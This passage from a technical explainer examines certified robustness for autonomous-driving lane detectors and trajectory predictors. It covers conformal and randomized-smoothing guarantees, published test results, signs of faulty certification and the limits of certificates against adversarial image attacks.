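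The guarantee is an average over inputs, and in these tests it allows wrong approvals on up to 5 per cent of them, or one a second at 20 frames a second. The errors can also cluster. If 4 per cent of the frames show heavy rain, all of those frames could be wrongly approved without breaking the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can accept these errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate. A version for lane detectors would first have to turn the tolerance into a yes-or-no question.

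The same group's earlier paper, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), already covers regression. Its method also handles the missing label by producing intervals that contain the true value, not just the clean prediction, with a stated probability under attack. The method measures errors on labelled calibration images, using one noisy copy of each, then makes the interval wide enough to cover nearly all of those errors.

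With a radius of 0.36 and noise of 0.25, a 90 per cent guarantee under attack requires covering 99.7 per cent of the noisy calibration errors. That takes about 310 labelled frames, while a 99.9 per cent guarantee would take about 340,000. The guarantee is also an average, and at 90 per cent it allows two frames a second to miss the true lane.

### What smoothing does without a certificate

Smoothing can make a network harder to attack even when nobody computes a bound. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this on two networks that predict the paths of other road users. The attacker drives slightly differently to cause a wrong prediction. The defence makes 20 noisy copies of the observed movement and averages the predictions.

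They added the noise either to the observed positions or to the control inputs, such as acceleration, that produce the movement. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and true paths, both without an attack and with an attack limited to 1 m. The noise corresponds to 0.25 m.

| Network and scene | No smoothing | Noise on positions | Noise on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
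| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 / 2.06 | 0.47 / 2.02 | 0.64 / 2.56 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 / 6.34 | 0.34 / 2.71 | 0.53 / 4.88 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 / 2.95 | 1.42 / 2.72 | 1.16 / 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 / 0.75 | 1.50 / 1.64 | 0.49 / 0.57 |

For each network, one type of noise reduced the error under attack in both scenes. Trajectron++ did best on roundabouts when it was also trained with noise on the controls. With noise corresponding to 0.5 m, its error under attack fell to 0.93 m.

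The wrong type or amount of noise made predictions worse. Adding noise to positions more than doubled ADAPT's error on roundabouts under attack. Heavier noise on the controls, without extra training, raised Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts from 4.99 to 10.60 m under the weakest attack. Even with the better type of noise and no attack, smoothing nearly tripled Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts, from 0.12 to 0.34 m, although Schumann and colleagues say that smoothing doesn't compromise accuracy in ordinary conditions.

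These measurements cover one method of attack, and Schumann and colleagues leave certified bounds to future work. For a lane detector, 20 copies would take 0.067 seconds, slightly longer than the interval between frames, so this kind of smoothing is almost fast enough to run on every frame. Camera images have far more input values, so it would take a separate test to show whether smoothing helps as much with them.

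### Signs of a faulty certification

A bound that jumps by about a lane width between similar frames usually means that the answers for some noisy copies come from the wrong line. With 2,000 copies, an increase from 95 to 105 outliers can cause the jump. A histogram of the answers then has two clusters about a lane width apart. Deleting the smaller cluster by hand invalidates the certificate, but a rule that selects the correct line is acceptable if the software applies it to every noisy copy separately.

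Only a comparison with labels reveals when narrow bounds surround a wrong lane. Heavy noise can also make a network output a typical lane, much like the constant detector above. A plot of the median offset against the labelled offset shows whether this has happened. If the median hardly changes while the true lane moves, the detector has stopped using the image.

A detector can have good benchmark scores but poor offset bounds for several reasons. The benchmark may use clean images on which the detector works well, so the first step is to repeat it on noisy copies. If the scores stay high, the software may have bounded the curve coefficients separately instead of bounding the offset. The remaining possible cause is distance, since TuSimple's 20-pixel limit allows 1 m of error at 50 m.

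A large gap between the certified error and the worst attack found can mean a loose bound or a weak attack. Chiang and colleagues used a weak attack. A fairer test would average over at least 128 noisy copies and use several starting points. If the strongest attack moves the median by 5 pixels and the bound is 6.6 pixels, the bound is loose by at most 1.6 pixels. If the attack moves the median by only half a pixel, the bound could be loose or the attack could still be too weak.

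If an attack exceeds the bound more often than the confidence level allows, the code probably contains a mistake. The noise scale is worth checking first. Many networks divide colour values by about 0.225 before processing them. If the software adds noise of 0.25 after this step, the noise on the original scale is only 0.056, and the radius is 0.08 instead of the claimed 0.36.

### Certified robustness and security

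A correct certification can still give a false sense of security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that important gaps remain between certificates and real deployment. They call one gap "detection without distinction", meaning that a certificate shows that an answer is stable around the received image, but not whether that image is clean or already attacked.

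An attack larger than the certified radius could move a lane detector's line by 40 pixels, to the same wrong position in every noisy copy of the image. The car would then compute a narrow interval around that position. *Certified but Fooled!* (2026) studies attacks of this kind on classifiers, which use imperceptible changes to the image and aim to produce a wrong answer with a large certified radius. These attacks don't contradict the smoothing theorem, because it only guarantees the answer for changes within the radius certified for the clean image. But a driver or controller would be wrong to treat a narrow interval as a sign of safety.

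Cullen and colleagues also object that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users may expect too much from the word "guaranteed". The labelled test partly addresses the first objection for lane detectors, because it gives the result in metres and compares it with the room beside the car. A claim that includes the threat set, the radius and the share of frames that failed would be harder to misread than "certified against attacks".

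No one seems to have published a direct reply to this paper, but earlier and later work partly answers it. Mangal and colleagues had already argued that certificates for small changes are a minimal requirement in security-critical uses. Certificates also end the cycle in which each new defence fails against the next attack, at least within the threat set. Mangal and colleagues concede that real attackers needn't stay within such limits and that few products use certified defences.

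The minimal-requirement argument is reasonable for robustness itself but weaker for certificates, because a robust detector can fail certification if the bound is loose. Passing at an L2 radius of 0.36 also does not guarantee robustness to a road patch.

Certified detection addresses the problem of telling clean inputs from attacked ones more directly, by guaranteeing that the system rejects successful attacks. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the margin, the difference between a classifier's two highest scores. If a small change has flipped the label, the changed image must still be close to the boundary between two labels, so its margin must be small. Given a proven limit on how fast the scores can change, the software can reject every image whose margin is small enough for such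 a flip to have happened.

This catches every successful attack within the radius, but it also rejects clean images near a boundary. In one test on small photographs, at a radius of 0.5, the method rejected 93.6 per cent of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2 per cent. For ordinary networks, a proven limit on the scores is too loose to use, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a limit for each image. On a standard network for small photographs, their detectors rejected every attack tested within the radius, but only 62 to 82 per cent of the attacks were both rejected and formally certified.

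A lane position has no such margin, but the choice of a row-anchor cell and the decision that a lane exists do. False alarms would be the main difficulty. In a more favourable test, with a larger network and a radius of 0.1, the method rejected 3.6 per cent of clean images. At 20 frames a second, that rate would interrupt lane keeping every 1.4 seconds on average. Interrupting only after several alarms in a row would reduce the interruptions, but the guarantee would then have to cover an attacker who keeps each run of alarms just short of the number required.
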